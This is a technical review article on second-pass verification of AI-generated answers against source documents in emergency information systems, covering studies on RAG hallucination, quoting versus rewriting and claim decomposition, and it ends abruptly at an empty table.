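# Checking AI answers a second time against sources in emergency information systems

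## How a second check against sources works

An emergency information system answers questions about shelters, evacuation, first aid or rescue from documents that an official body endorses. Many emergency chatbots still rely on dropdown menus or canned replies, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes in describing CrisisChat, its project for directing people to shelters during floods. Newer systems use a language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, so that people can ask in their own words and get a reply that fits their situation. However, nobody has approved the wording of the reply in advance, and the model can write a fluent sentence that none of the documents support. Such a sentence is usually called a hallucination when the system presents it as fact.

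A second check against sources is meant to catch unsupported sentences in an AI answer before anyone acts on them. After the model writes its answer, the system searches the documents again, compares the answer with what it finds, and flags or withholds whatever the documents don't support.

The answer usually comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has three steps. First, the operator builds an index, using software to cut every document in the collection (the corpus) into short passages and store each one as keywords or as a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Second, when a question comes in, the system searches the index for the handful of passages that match best. Third, it gives the question and those passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them. If all goes well, someone who asks whether to seal the windows after a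 chemical spill gets a reply that follows the civil protection agency's page on sheltering indoors. Search and generation make up the first pass, which produces a draft.

### What a single pass lets through

These steps don't force the model to use only the passages, or to decline to answer when the passages contain no answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often commercial RAG products answer anyway. It tested products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and all three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

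The study took 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark, collected one web document per question and loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product. A later check found that 18 documents did not state the answer to their question. These gaps were unintentional, but the study kept them because a product that answers only from its corpus should decline all 18 questions. Each product received every question three times and so gave 3,000 responses, including 54 to questions the corpus could not answer. Three language models from different makers graded the answers without knowing which product had written them.

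| Product | Model behind it | Answered, of 54 trials with no answer in the corpus | Wrong answers on the other questions, per 3,000 responses | Share of all questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 64 | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 | no count given; roughly 50 | 3.3% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 70 | 0.2% |

The OpenAI figure in the fourth column is an estimate from the published rates. With 94.8% right and 3.3% declined, about 57 answers in 3,000 were wrong, and six of those were on the gap questions.

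Of Gemini's 53 answers to questions the corpus could not settle, 33 were factually right because the model had learned the facts in training. This does little harm with public trivia, but a model cannot have learned the opening hours of a school gym that became a shelter this morning. In such cases, Do Rosario and colleagues expect models to invent answers confidently, though they did not test any.

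Outside the gap questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages. The search had returned material that did not settle the question, and the model answered anyway. A source link under an answer is therefore very weak evidence that the source supports it, which is a more direct reason for a second check.

Declining to answer can also do harm. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times when the corpus held the answer, and in an emergency each of those refusals would leave someone without help. Which product looks best depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Gemini has the highest plain accuracy, at 96.8%. The paper also uses a scale on which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal scores 0, with any answer to a gap question counting as wrong. A system that is right with probability *p* then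 earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which beats declining only when *p* is above 0.8. OpenAI's product comes first on that scale and CustomGPT.ai's comes last, although the difference between CustomGPT.ai and Gemini is within the noise.

The authors' own product does not win, which makes their conflict of interest less worrying, and they have released their logs. However, the OpenAI and Gemini products received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents held no answer, and CustomGPT.ai's did not. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The tests did not add a second pass to any product, so the results measure the problem that such a pass would have to solve, in a setting somewhat removed from emergencies.

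### From draft to decision

*Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke, 2026) presents a prototype for ambulance and dispatch work that goes through the whole sequence. One example draft contains the sentence "Treat nausea with dimenhydrinate". Dimenhydrinate is a common anti-sickness drug.

1. **Draft.** The first pass produces an answer, and the system holds it back from the user.
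2. **Claims.** Software splits the draft into claims, statements that it can check one at a time. The sentence about nausea yields one claim that the drug suits the condition and another that nothing about the patient rules it out.
3. **New search.** Each claim becomes a search query of its own. Here the search should bring up the local operating procedure for anti-sickness drugs.
4. **Comparison.** A checker, which can be a language model or a simpler classifier, decides whether the passages support each claim. The SRCoT checker records which passage goes with which claim, lists missing facts such as the patient's age and allergies, and marks warning words such as "contraindication".
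5. **Decision.** A fixed rule picks the next action: release the answer, search again, rewrite the draft with the new passages, or abstain and ask a person.

Broszio and colleagues ran this procedure on invented cases, using a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The run records contained passages attributed to the wrong document store, claims without full evidence and unsafe assumptions that remained after the loop. They conclude that the prototype shows the procedure can run locally and that a person can inspect each step. They do not claim that it reduces hallucination, and they did not compare it with an ordinary single pass.

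### Three designs that share a name

This second check has no standard name. "Double verification" comes from one paper on an emergency assistant. The survey *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) puts it under the heading "post-generation response correction", and *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) uses "claim-level verification". Because the same labels cover three rather different designs, it is more useful to look at what evidence the checker receives.

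In a **self-review**, the model rereads its own answer without new evidence. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) tested this in a first-aid assistant that runs on a phone without a network. A small model, Gemma 2B, wrote an answer, checked it against a list of dangers (such as removing a tourniquet or giving water to an unconscious person) and labelled it safe or unsafe. If the label was unsafe, a fixed message replaced the answer, telling the user to keep the person still, watch their breathing and give no food, drink or medication. The check made no measurable difference to the average score over 41 questions, which was 2.32 out of 5 with it and 2.34 without it. The number of answers that all four judges flagged as dangerous fell from four to two, but the number flagged by at least one judge stayed at nine.

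Gemma 2B is very small by current standards, and a larger model might catch more errors. But whatever led a model to write a wrong step usually still affects it when it rereads the step. Chain-of-Verification, a better-known related method, tries to avoid this by having the model write questions about its draft, answer them separately and revise the draft if necessary. *Beyond Component Strength* says that the developers of Chain-of-Verification reported fewer hallucinations on a range of tasks but did not measure how it handles questions that have no answer.

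A **same-passage check** does bring in the sources, but only those that the first search found. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) has an example: once the model has written an answer with citations, software scores the retrieved documents again for relevance to each claim and corrects the citations. A check of this kind saves a search and can expose a claim that strays from the passages. What it cannot do is find a passage that the first search missed, and first searches miss a good deal. In a small test with ambulance-service questions, in *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025), a direct search put a relevant passage in first place for 44% of questions and somewhere in the top ten for 78%. For more than one question in five, then, a checker with those ten passages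 would have had nothing relevant to compare the answer with. (A language model judged the relevance, so the figures are approximate.)

A small change in a question's wording can make a search miss the relevant passage. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, describes two nearly identical questions that got different answers. One search returned a passage on how to manage the condition, while the other returned a passage from the same document that only defines it. Checking the second answer against the passages retrieved for it would have found no error.

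A **fresh-search check**, which SRCoT attempts, uses the draft's claims as new search queries. This can help because a draft often contains words that the question lacked. For example, if a caller mentions feeling sick and the draft names a drug, a search for that drug can find the procedure that restricts its use. Only this design is a full second pass. It takes longer, and it still depends on the corpus. If no document covers the point, searching again will not help, and if a document is out of date or has been tampered with, the check will not catch its errors.

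Some systems search repeatedly before they write an answer, which is different from checking the answer afterwards. The hazard assistant in *Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports* (2025) judges whether its passages are sufficient and, if they are not, searches online or rewrites the question, for up to five rounds. It writes the answer after this loop ends, so the answer can still depart from good evidence.

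### Supported, true and complete

A claim is supported (or "grounded") if a source passage states or implies it. It is true if it matches the world. An answer is complete if it contains every fact or step the user needs. A second pass tests support, but an answer can be supported without being true or complete, and it can be true or complete without being supported.

A claim can be true even if the source text does not support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it is not in the source text, so a strict checker will flag it and the user may lose a true statement.

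It is more dangerous when a checker passes a wrong answer because it matches an outdated source. *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2025) reports what happened when the public chatbot of Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, was asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained. The chatbot replied that the "latest" update, from 10 June, put the fire at 50% contained. That update was six days old, and containment had reached 85%. A checker that compared the answer with the 10 June update would have passed it. This error made the fire look worse than it was, but an outdated update on a spreading fire would make it look less serious.

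An answer can be supported by its source but incomplete. Suppose ten minutes of firm pressure has not slowed bleeding from a forearm. The reference answer in *HandsOnAid*, which follows Australian and New Zealand guidelines, is to apply a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound and not over a joint, tighten it until the bleeding stops, write down the time, and leave it on. That text fully supports the answer "apply a tourniquet above the wound and tighten it", but a user following this shorter answer could put the tourniquet over the elbow or take it off after a few minutes.

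Checking claim by claim cannot catch this, because the missing step is not in the answer and so never becomes a claim. The system would also have to check the passage against the answer. When Salvi and colleagues put the forearm question to their fine-tuned model, its answer recommended more pressure and did not mention a tourniquet. Their safety gate could not have added the tourniquet. At best, it could have replaced the advice with a fixed message, which could score no more than 2 out of 5 under their scoring rules.

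### Who would rely on the check

People now use language models in most parts of disaster work. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys uses from public warnings and evacuation advice to rescue plans and robot guidance. For a second check, these settings differ mainly in who reads the answer and whether that person could spot a mistake.

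The users of a public disaster chatbot are usually laypeople, with no expert between them and the chatbot. Jiao, Park and colleagues (2025) describe such a chatbot in *SafeMate*, the source of the phrase "double verification". It answers questions from documents by US bodies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They write in their introduction that a second RAG pass rechecks every answer against its retrieved sources, and that the system flags or rejects answers with too little support.

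The paper's methods section does not explain the second check. It covers the index, the search and a technique for summarising long documents in layers, but it does not describe a checker, a threshold for rejection or what the user sees after a rejection. It is unclear whether "second RAG pass" means a new search or another look at the passages already found. The worked example, a chemical spill near the user's home, goes from the question through search and summary to the answer without a check.

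The experiments do not settle the matter either. Jiao and colleagues put 100 preparedness questions to SafeMate and to two plain language models without any document search, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 0 to 5. For groundedness SafeMate scored 4.12, against 2.80 for GPT-4o and 2.44 for GPT-3.5. They credit this partly to "retrieval-based double checking", but document search alone could account for the whole difference, and they did not test a version of SafeMate with the check removed. They also give no count of rejected answers. So SafeMate's authors say that it runs a second check, and they have published nothing that would let anyone confirm it or estimate its effect. (In correctness, incidentally, SafeMate led GPT-4o by 4.74 to 4.73. Much better support came with almost no gain in truth.)

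First-aid assistants also serve laypeople, often where there is no ambulance nearby or no phone signal. Without a signal, the corpus and the checker have to fit on the phone. The HandsOnAid model already took about 15 seconds to produce a full answer on a phone, without a check.

With tools for dispatchers and rescue coordinators, a trained person sees the answer before anyone acts on it. *DispatchMAS* (2025) grounds a simulated dispatcher in emergency protocols, for use in training and evaluation, not live calls. Climate RADAR, the system in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), serves citizens as well as responders and municipal emergency managers. It compares each recommendation with a risk index and a set of decision rules, and sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer. This check happens after the draft is written, but it uses rules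 and numbers instead of a new search of the documents.

No emergency service has publicly documented a second check of its AI answers. The best-described live system is the Cal Fire chatbot, which answers from the agency's own websites. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025) announced the chatbot in May 2025. The Markup's reporters mention no check after the bot answers. They found that it could not tell users about evacuation orders, and that it listed the contents of an evacuation kit under one phrasing of the question but not when they asked about a "go bag".

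A vendor could be running such a check without saying so. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,179 AI products for the field and rarely found verifiable assurance about how their makers govern them. They worked almost entirely from public information and did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform. Buyers may know little more. In *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), staff at a 911 centre that serves a city of 900,000 said the supplier of their automatic translation tool had given them no evaluation data.

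Unofficial use is even harder to see. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency agencies bar their staff from using generative AI, but most of the experts he cites think its use is already widespread. In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a jet of high winds. The graphic was wrong, and the error went unnoticed until a meteorologist spotted it.

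## Choose between quoting sources and checking rewritten answers

A system that shows users only text copied from official documents has no rewritten claims to check. Some first-aid apps already work this way, including Salvi and colleagues' example, the American Red Cross app, which offers preloaded instructions on specific topics. A language model could improve such an app by letting users ask questions in their own words and finding the relevant official text to quote. Alternatively, the model could rewrite the material, and a second pass could check the result against the sources. Designers should choose between these approaches first, because quoted and rewritten answers go wrong in different ways.

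### Four ways to pick text from a guideline

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested quoting on British clinical guidelines, with three sets of questions:

- **UCLH:** 96 questions on 24 acute-care topics at University College London Hospital. The guidelines are short, at 746 words on average, and doctors on the team wrote the questions.
- **Somerset:** 50 questions on six guidelines from an NHS trust, mostly about complications of cancer and its treatment. These guidelines average 3,153 words.
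- **NICE:** 500 questions on ten guidelines from the UK's national guidance body, averaging 5,224 words. GPT-4o-mini generated the questions and human experts reviewed them.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own machines, answered the UCLH and Somerset questions. A smaller Qwen model also answered the UCLH set. The team used DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-mini for NICE. All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

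Under every strategy the model first picks exactly one guideline from a list of topics. The strategies differ in what happens next.

**COPY** prompts the model to reproduce the relevant lines word for word. **Safety** prompts it to give the smallest set of full sentences that answers the question and to label each one as answering the question, adding required detail, or being safety-critical.

In **LINES**, software numbers every line of the guideline and gives the numbered text to the model with the question. The model replies with line numbers, such as 12–18 and 23, and a program prints those lines. Because the model writes none of the words that the user reads, it cannot misquote the guideline.

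**JuniorDoc** uses two model calls. The first plays a junior doctor and drafts an answer without seeing any document. The second receives the question, the draft and the guideline, and picks out guideline sentences that support, add to or correct the draft. The user sees only those sentences.

The table gives precision and recall for each strategy. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the system's answer. The UCLH and Somerset figures are for GPT-OSS-120B, and the NICE figures are ranges across three models.

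| Strategy | Prompt asks for | UCLH precision / recall | Somerset precision / recall | NICE precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | the minimum | 79% / 83% | 42% / 53% | 59–65% / 83–89% |
| LINES | the maximum | 54% / 94% | 23% / 57% | 15–29% / 85–94% |
| Safety | the smallest set | 74% / 80% | 41% / 49% | 37–46% / 80–88% |
| JuniorDoc | the maximum | 42% / 87% | 12% / 64% | 23–42% / 90–92% |

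(The Somerset scores are low partly because clinicians wrote those reference answers in their own words, so even a perfect quotation would share only some of them.)

Ive and colleagues recommend LINES for short, protocol-like documents because of its recall, but I think the second column of the table considerably weakens that argument.

The paper describes LINES as choosing a minimal set of lines, but the instructions in its prompt are to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when unsure. COPY's instructions are to select as little as will answer the question. Part of the gap in recall, perhaps most of it, therefore comes from this difference in instructions rather than from the line numbers. LINES answers at UCLH also averaged 109 words, against 45 for COPY and 39 for the reference answers.

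### What filtering removes

Word overlap cannot distinguish a harmless omission from a dangerous one, so three clinicians on the team rated the LINES and Safety answers to the 96 UCLH questions against the original guidelines. They did not rate COPY or JuniorDoc.

| Strategy | Just right | Minor omission | Major omission | Minor addition | Major addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINES | 62.5% | 8.3% | 0% | 22.9% | 6.2% |
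| Safety | 51.0% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 1.0% |

The clinicians rated 85% of Safety's answers very relevant, compared with 70% for LINES. But 16 of Safety's 96 answers left out something major, and none of the LINES answers did. The three clinicians had only 12 questions in common and agreed unanimously on completeness for six of them, so the exact percentages are rough, but the difference in major omissions is large enough to take seriously.

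One question asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. With the Safety prompt, the model returned the core drugs but left out the stomach-protecting medicine that goes with them, the advice on side effects and the cardiology follow-up. The prompt had told it to keep safety-critical sentences, but also to keep as few sentences as possible. An instruction like "add a stomach-protecting drug" doesn't look like an answer to the question, so the model has to recognise it as safety-critical to keep it. Checking whether the sources support the remaining sentences would not reveal these omissions, so a separate search for missing steps is needed.

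Text can also go missing before the model sees it. In a further test, Ive and colleagues gave the models only the best-matching sections of each NICE guideline, about 835 words in all. Both LINES and JuniorDoc then recovered fewer of the reference answers' medical terms than they had with the whole guideline. LINES fell from 85–94% to 72–73%, and JuniorDoc from 95–97% to 67–70%. The researchers count it in LINES's favour that it recovered more terms than JuniorDoc in this test. On the Somerset guidelines, the same narrowing raised LINES's word recall from 57% to 65%, so an operator would have to test this step on its own documents.

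*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, 2026) shows how easily a score can hide this kind of loss. It describes a system that answers patients with sentences taken from an educational website. The system uses GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model. After the draft, a second call to the same model checks whether the answer addresses the question, without running a new search. If it does, the model cuts the answer down to the most relevant text. Otherwise, the system replaces it with a fixed refusal.

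Over 109 questions, the second classifier changed three scores:

- Recall of the reference answer's words fell by 13%.
- Precision on BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, fell by 11%.
- Intersection over union, the length of the shared text divided by the combined length of both answers without double counting, rose by 24%.

The third score, which the study treats as evidence of better answers, can rise when a draft is cut, even if the cut removes part of the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer has 40 words and the draft has 80, including all 40. The score is 40/80, or 0.5. If the draft is cut to 30 words, all from the reference, the score rises to 30/40, or 0.75, although a quarter of the reference answer is now missing.

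Zhang argues that no important clinical detail was lost, because the classifier had to give reasons for its final yes or no. This is weak evidence, since the same model did the cutting and the judging, and no clinician tested the result. The classifier was right on 91% of the factual questions and 96% of those the system should refuse, but on only 71% of the 17 questions that called for general advice.

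### Why drafting helped in long documents

JuniorDoc closely resembles the second pass, since it writes a draft and then looks for evidence. Unlike the second pass, it discards the draft and looks through one guideline that the model already has instead of running a new search. It also has no rule for withholding an answer when the guideline supports nothing in the draft.

As in a fresh-search check, the draft supplies details that the question lacks, such as blood tests and referral thresholds when the question mentions only tiredness and swollen ankles. Ive and colleagues think this helps the model pinpoint evidence in a long guideline, and the NICE results fit that explanation. With all three models, JuniorDoc recovered more of the medical terms than LINES and gave shorter answers (for example, 96 words against 225 with Qwen3-235B). Both prompts asked for the maximum, so this comparison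 is fairer than the one between LINES and COPY.

The evidence step can also repair a draft. When the junior doctor was asked when it is safe to reset an irregular heartbeat, the draft answer relied on how long ago the problem began. The guideline sentences added a second condition, that nothing obvious had triggered the problem.

Drafting did not help at UCLH, where a whole guideline fits on a page or two. JuniorDoc had lower recall than LINES and gave longer answers. Drafting may also work less well in emergency work than with NICE guidelines, which are public and were probably in the models' training data, so the models can draft well without looking them up. A county's new evacuation plan would not be in that data, and a wrong draft could lead the search to the wrong passages. SafeLLM did not measure how often that happened.

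### Quoting from a stream of crisis reports

Extraction can also work on material that arrives during a disaster. *Multi Stage Retrieval for Web Search During Crisis* (Tcaciuc, Rege Cambrin and Garza, 2025) describes a system that compiles daily summaries for emergency responders from news, tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts. The system removes duplicates and off-topic material, runs a keyword search, and then does a slower search by meaning on the remaining texts. The summary consists of the top-ranked texts themselves.

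The full pipeline took 1,024 seconds per event on average. Searching by meaning alone took 1,092 seconds and keyword search alone took 914, with almost no difference in how closely the summaries matched the reference ones. These are batch times for events that last several days and have dozens of standing questions each, so they are a poor guide to how long one caller would wait. For a daily summary, 17 minutes of processing is fast enough.

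This pipeline also filters heavily. It deletes every text that contains a question mark, on the grounds that questions don't report facts. It would delete a post that says a bridge is down and asks whether anyone is hurt.

### Does quoting eliminate hallucination?

SafeLLM states in its summary of strategies that LINES "Eliminates hallucination". This is true in the narrow sense that the model cannot invent a sentence. Not every system that quotes sources has this protection, and a user can still form a false belief.

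A model asked to quote a source may misquote it. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, worked on questions like those that arise in aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow the approved wording. They asked three small open models to put quotations in brackets and counted how many appeared word for word in the source. The averages ranged from 64% to 87%, and the lowest result on any dataset was 37%. In one case, the source described a test as open to "anyone", but the model's quotation read "anyone in the general public".

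Their remedy is software that, once the model opens a bracket, blocks every next word that would not continue a passage in the source. This raised the share of exact quotations to between 98% and 100%. On the medical dataset with the longest source texts, it also raised the time per answer from about 2 seconds to more than 6. LINES gets the same guarantee by looking up the text. A system like COPY could at least compare each finished quotation with the source and reject any that differ.

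A quotation can be exact and still be irrelevant to the question. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested quote-only answers to questions about research papers, using 100 pairs of a question and a passage, 53 of which had a passage with nothing relevant in it. One language model, with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, returned no quotation for only 35 pairs, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant passages. A small classifier trained for the task returned no quotation for 60 pairs, and a larger share of the words it selected was relevant, but it found only 45% of the relevant words. Research papers are harder to search than emergency instructions, but clinicians still rated four of the 96 LINES answers at UCLH irrelevant.

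A quotation can also stop too early. The lines in the UCLH guidelines average about ten words, so an instruction and its exception can easily fall on different lines. "Give the second dose" misleads if the next line is "unless blood pressure is low". Yasuno (2026), in *Disaster Question Answering with LoRA Efficiency and Accurate End Position*, trained a small model to mark the answer in Japanese disaster documents. It found the right start for 65.3% of questions and the right end for 70.4%. Many of the misses may be off by only a word or two, but losing a single word such as "not" could reverse an instruction.

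Joining accurate quotations can create a new claim. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 news summaries made entirely of source text, from 16 systems, and found a misleading problem in 30.3%. One article said that more than 200 climbers had died attempting Mount Everest and, separately, that an expedition would clean up rubbish there. The summary joined the two statements as if the climbers had died cleaning up. Most of the problems were milder, such as a "he" or a "but" that referred to nothing. Summaries that used the first three sentences of the article had the fewest problems, which is a good reason to quote unbroken blocks.

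Finally, the source itself may be wrong. Tcaciuc and colleagues can trace every line of a summary to a post, but the post may be a rumour. A quote-only version of Cal Fire's chatbot would have accurately quoted the same six-day-old containment figure.

A quoting system therefore still needs a second check, though a different one. Software can easily confirm that the wording matches the source. It is harder to decide whether the quotation answers the user's question and whether the text just before or after it contains a condition that the quotation leaves out.

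### When to quote and when to rewrite

SafeLLM does not test a system in which a model rewrites the guideline and a checker reviews the result, so it cannot show whether that is safer than quoting. The choice has to depend on the documents and their readers.

Quoting suits protocol-like text, such as drug doses, tourniquet steps and dispatch procedures, where each instruction is short, complete and already written for the person who will follow it. The system should quote the whole step with its conditions, even if that adds a few lines, because a trained dispatcher can skip an unnecessary line much more easily than notice a missing one.

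Rewriting is useful when an answer has to combine sources. Someone who must evacuate with a relative on oxygen may need the evacuation order, the list of shelters with power and the advice on moving oxygen cylinders. SafeLLM's first step would pick only one of these documents. A quoting system could search all three, but it would then have to arrange extracts that weren't written to be read together. A model can connect them in a few sentences, which then need to be checked against the sources.

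Translation also produces new wording, so a translated quotation needs a check unless the agency approved the translation beforehand. If an agency stores an approved translation of every line, the model could choose line numbers and the program could print the approved translations of those lines in the user's language. The same method would work for plain-language versions. It only suits text that changes slowly, since nobody can approve 70 translations of an evacuation order in the minutes before it goes out.

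A frightened reader may be unable to follow official prose. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared answers ranging from direct quotes to free writing by a GPT-4 system. As answers moved from quotes to free writing, people's ratings of usefulness rose by more than 200%, but citation coverage fell by more than half and people took three times as long to verify a cited sentence. Someone standing in floodwater will not check the sources, so the system has to do it for them.

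Many services could combine the two approaches. The model writes a short opening in plain language, such as "The bleeding hasn't slowed, so do this next", and the program inserts the official tourniquet steps unchanged. The second pass then only has to check whether the sources support the model's own sentences and whether the steps are right for this patient. In the 2024 comparison, working quotations into a single response also made answers more fluent.

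## Split the answer into claims and search again

Any sentence that a model writes itself needs its own evidence, whether it is part of a full answer or a short opening above quoted steps. The usual way to find that evidence is to split the text into claims and search for each one. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) call this pattern retrieval-grounded self-verification in *SoK*, a survey of systems in which a language model controls its own searches. In their version, the system finally revises the draft and attaches citations. They list medical, legal and compliance work as typical uses.

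### Where the parts came from

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searched for evidence after a model had finished writing. A second model call wrote questions about the text, and software searched Google for each question and kept the most relevant snippet. Another call compared the snippet with the text, and if they disagreed, a further call edited the text. On factual answers, human raters found that the evidence fully supported 35% of sentences before editing and 43% afterwards. RARR tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence, which is the wrong default for emergency advice.

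The following year, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked units smaller than a sentence. They broke biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. For ChatGPT at the time, the share was 58%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Accepting or rejecting such a sentence as a whole means either letting an error through or discarding something true.

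FActScore gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the sources do not contradict each other. Both choices are reasonable for biographies, but in a flood a wrong route matters far more than a wrong phone number, and afternoon notices often contradict those from the morning.

Chain-of-Verification, the self-checking method mentioned earlier, originally had no document search. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model answer the questions about its draft from memory, though Mishra and colleagues still cite the method as an example of their retrieval pattern. The paper's most useful result is that a model tends to repeat a mistake when the draft containing it is in view. On biographies, the FActScore result was 55.9 without checking and 60.8 when the model answered the check questions with its draft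 in view. It rose to 63.7 when the model answered each question separately, without the draft, and to 71.4 with an extra step that compared each answer with the draft.

### Split without losing the conditions

Suppose that at 6 p.m. during a flood, someone in the Riverside district asks where to go tonight with a dog. The system drafts this answer: "The shelter at Northfield School is open tonight. It accepts pets, and you can reach it by Mill Bridge." The first search used an index that the county rebuilds at 9 each morning. It returned the morning's shelter list, the county's pet policy and a route sheet from last year's flood plan. Together, these support the whole draft.

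"It accepts pets" is useless as a search query, because nothing in it identifies the shelter. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out a sensible order of work for a model that splits text. For each sentence, the model decides whether there is anything to check. It then rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense alone, using the user's question and the two sentences on either side, and notes how the parts relate to each other. Only after that does it split the sentence into claims. In the example, this should produce three:

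1. The shelter at Northfield School is open on the evening of 14 March.
2. The shelter at Northfield School accepts pets on the evening of 14 March.
3. People in Riverside can reach the shelter at Northfield School by Mill Bridge on the evening of 14 March.

The splitter has to work out the date from "tonight" and the district from the question. Without the date, last year's route sheet would support the third claim.

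The place a rule applies to needs the same care, because a rule from one city can match a question from the next city almost word for word and still not apply there. *GeoRisk-RAG* (2026) introduces a set of 449 wildfire questions and answers, of which 46% apply to a city, 13% to a county and 39% to a state.

When an answer is split into claims, conditions are the easiest part to lose. "Stay indoors unless you smell gas" must stay one claim. If the splitter drops the second half, the remaining claim is dangerous. If it makes the second half a separate claim, the system will search for a document showing that the user smells gas. The splitter in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) keeps negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may" and "must" for this reason. It also works from the answer alone, so the retrieved passages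 can't influence how it words the claims.

Models are already fairly good at splitting answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. But a claim such as "The shelter at Northfield School accepts pets" would pass this test because it makes sense on its own, even though it leaves out the date given in the answer.

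*The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites work showing that aggressive splitting strips context and adds noise. Its remedy is to score the evidence against the full claim again. Studies have found conflicting results on whether splitting helps fact-checking at all. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: splitting helps only if each small claim gets its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, and otherwise it can make the results worse.

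*SUCEA* (2025) explains that a query containing several facts often retrieves evidence for only some of them. It therefore makes sense to split the answer only until one search can settle each claim, and to give the checker the original sentence along with the claim.

### Search with a question, not with the claim

The simplest method, searching for the claim itself, works rather badly. Gao and colleagues compared RARR's questions with searching for each sentence as written and with searching for the whole text at once. The table shows automatic scores, out of 100, for how well the retrieved evidence supported the text before and after editing.

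| Search query | Factual answers | Chains of reasoning | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the text | 45.6 → 54.9 | 37.6 → 45.1 | 18.8 → 29.4 |
| Each sentence as written | 49.1 → 52.1 | 43.7 → 44.3 | 19.0 → 19.6 |
| The whole text | 45.4 → 47.2 | 39.4 → 30.3 | 19.7 → 20.6 |

In the first two columns, searching for the draft's sentences gave the highest scores before any editing, because it found evidence that already agreed with the draft. The editing step then changed little, which is a problem when the draft is wrong. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches, and a search for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim. A search for the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

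The same thing would happen at Mill Bridge. A query such as "reach Northfield School by Mill Bridge" closely resembles the old route sheet and will probably retrieve it again. The question "What is the status of Mill Bridge on 14 March?" does not imply an answer.

Dhuliawala and colleagues found a similar effect when the model answered from memory. On a list-writing task, precision was 0.22 with open check questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. The difference is small, and the task had only 55 questions. In their examples, ChatGPT tended to answer yes to yes/no questions, whether or not the fact in the question was correct.

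Newer models are still prone to this problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in artificial worlds where sources were balanced between a right and a wrong answer. Planting the wrong answer before the search began lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied considerably. Two GPT-5.6 models failed mostly at retrieval. Others, including GLM-5, opened the contrary evidence and still answered wrongly. Neutral queries can help only with retrieval failures.

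The system can also protect the verdict by keeping its working notes from the checker. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one component chooses the search queries and may use its own interim answers to choose the next query. The component that gives the verdict reads only the claim and the source passages.

One query per claim may not be enough. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) writes several queries for each claim, from different angles. RARR ran its question writer three times and pooled the questions. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 texts, these questions covered every point in more than 80% of them, so some texts still went partly unchecked.

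### What the new search finds

In the invented example, the second pass searches the morning index again, along with a live feed of county notices.

| Claim | Query | Best passage |
|---|---|---|
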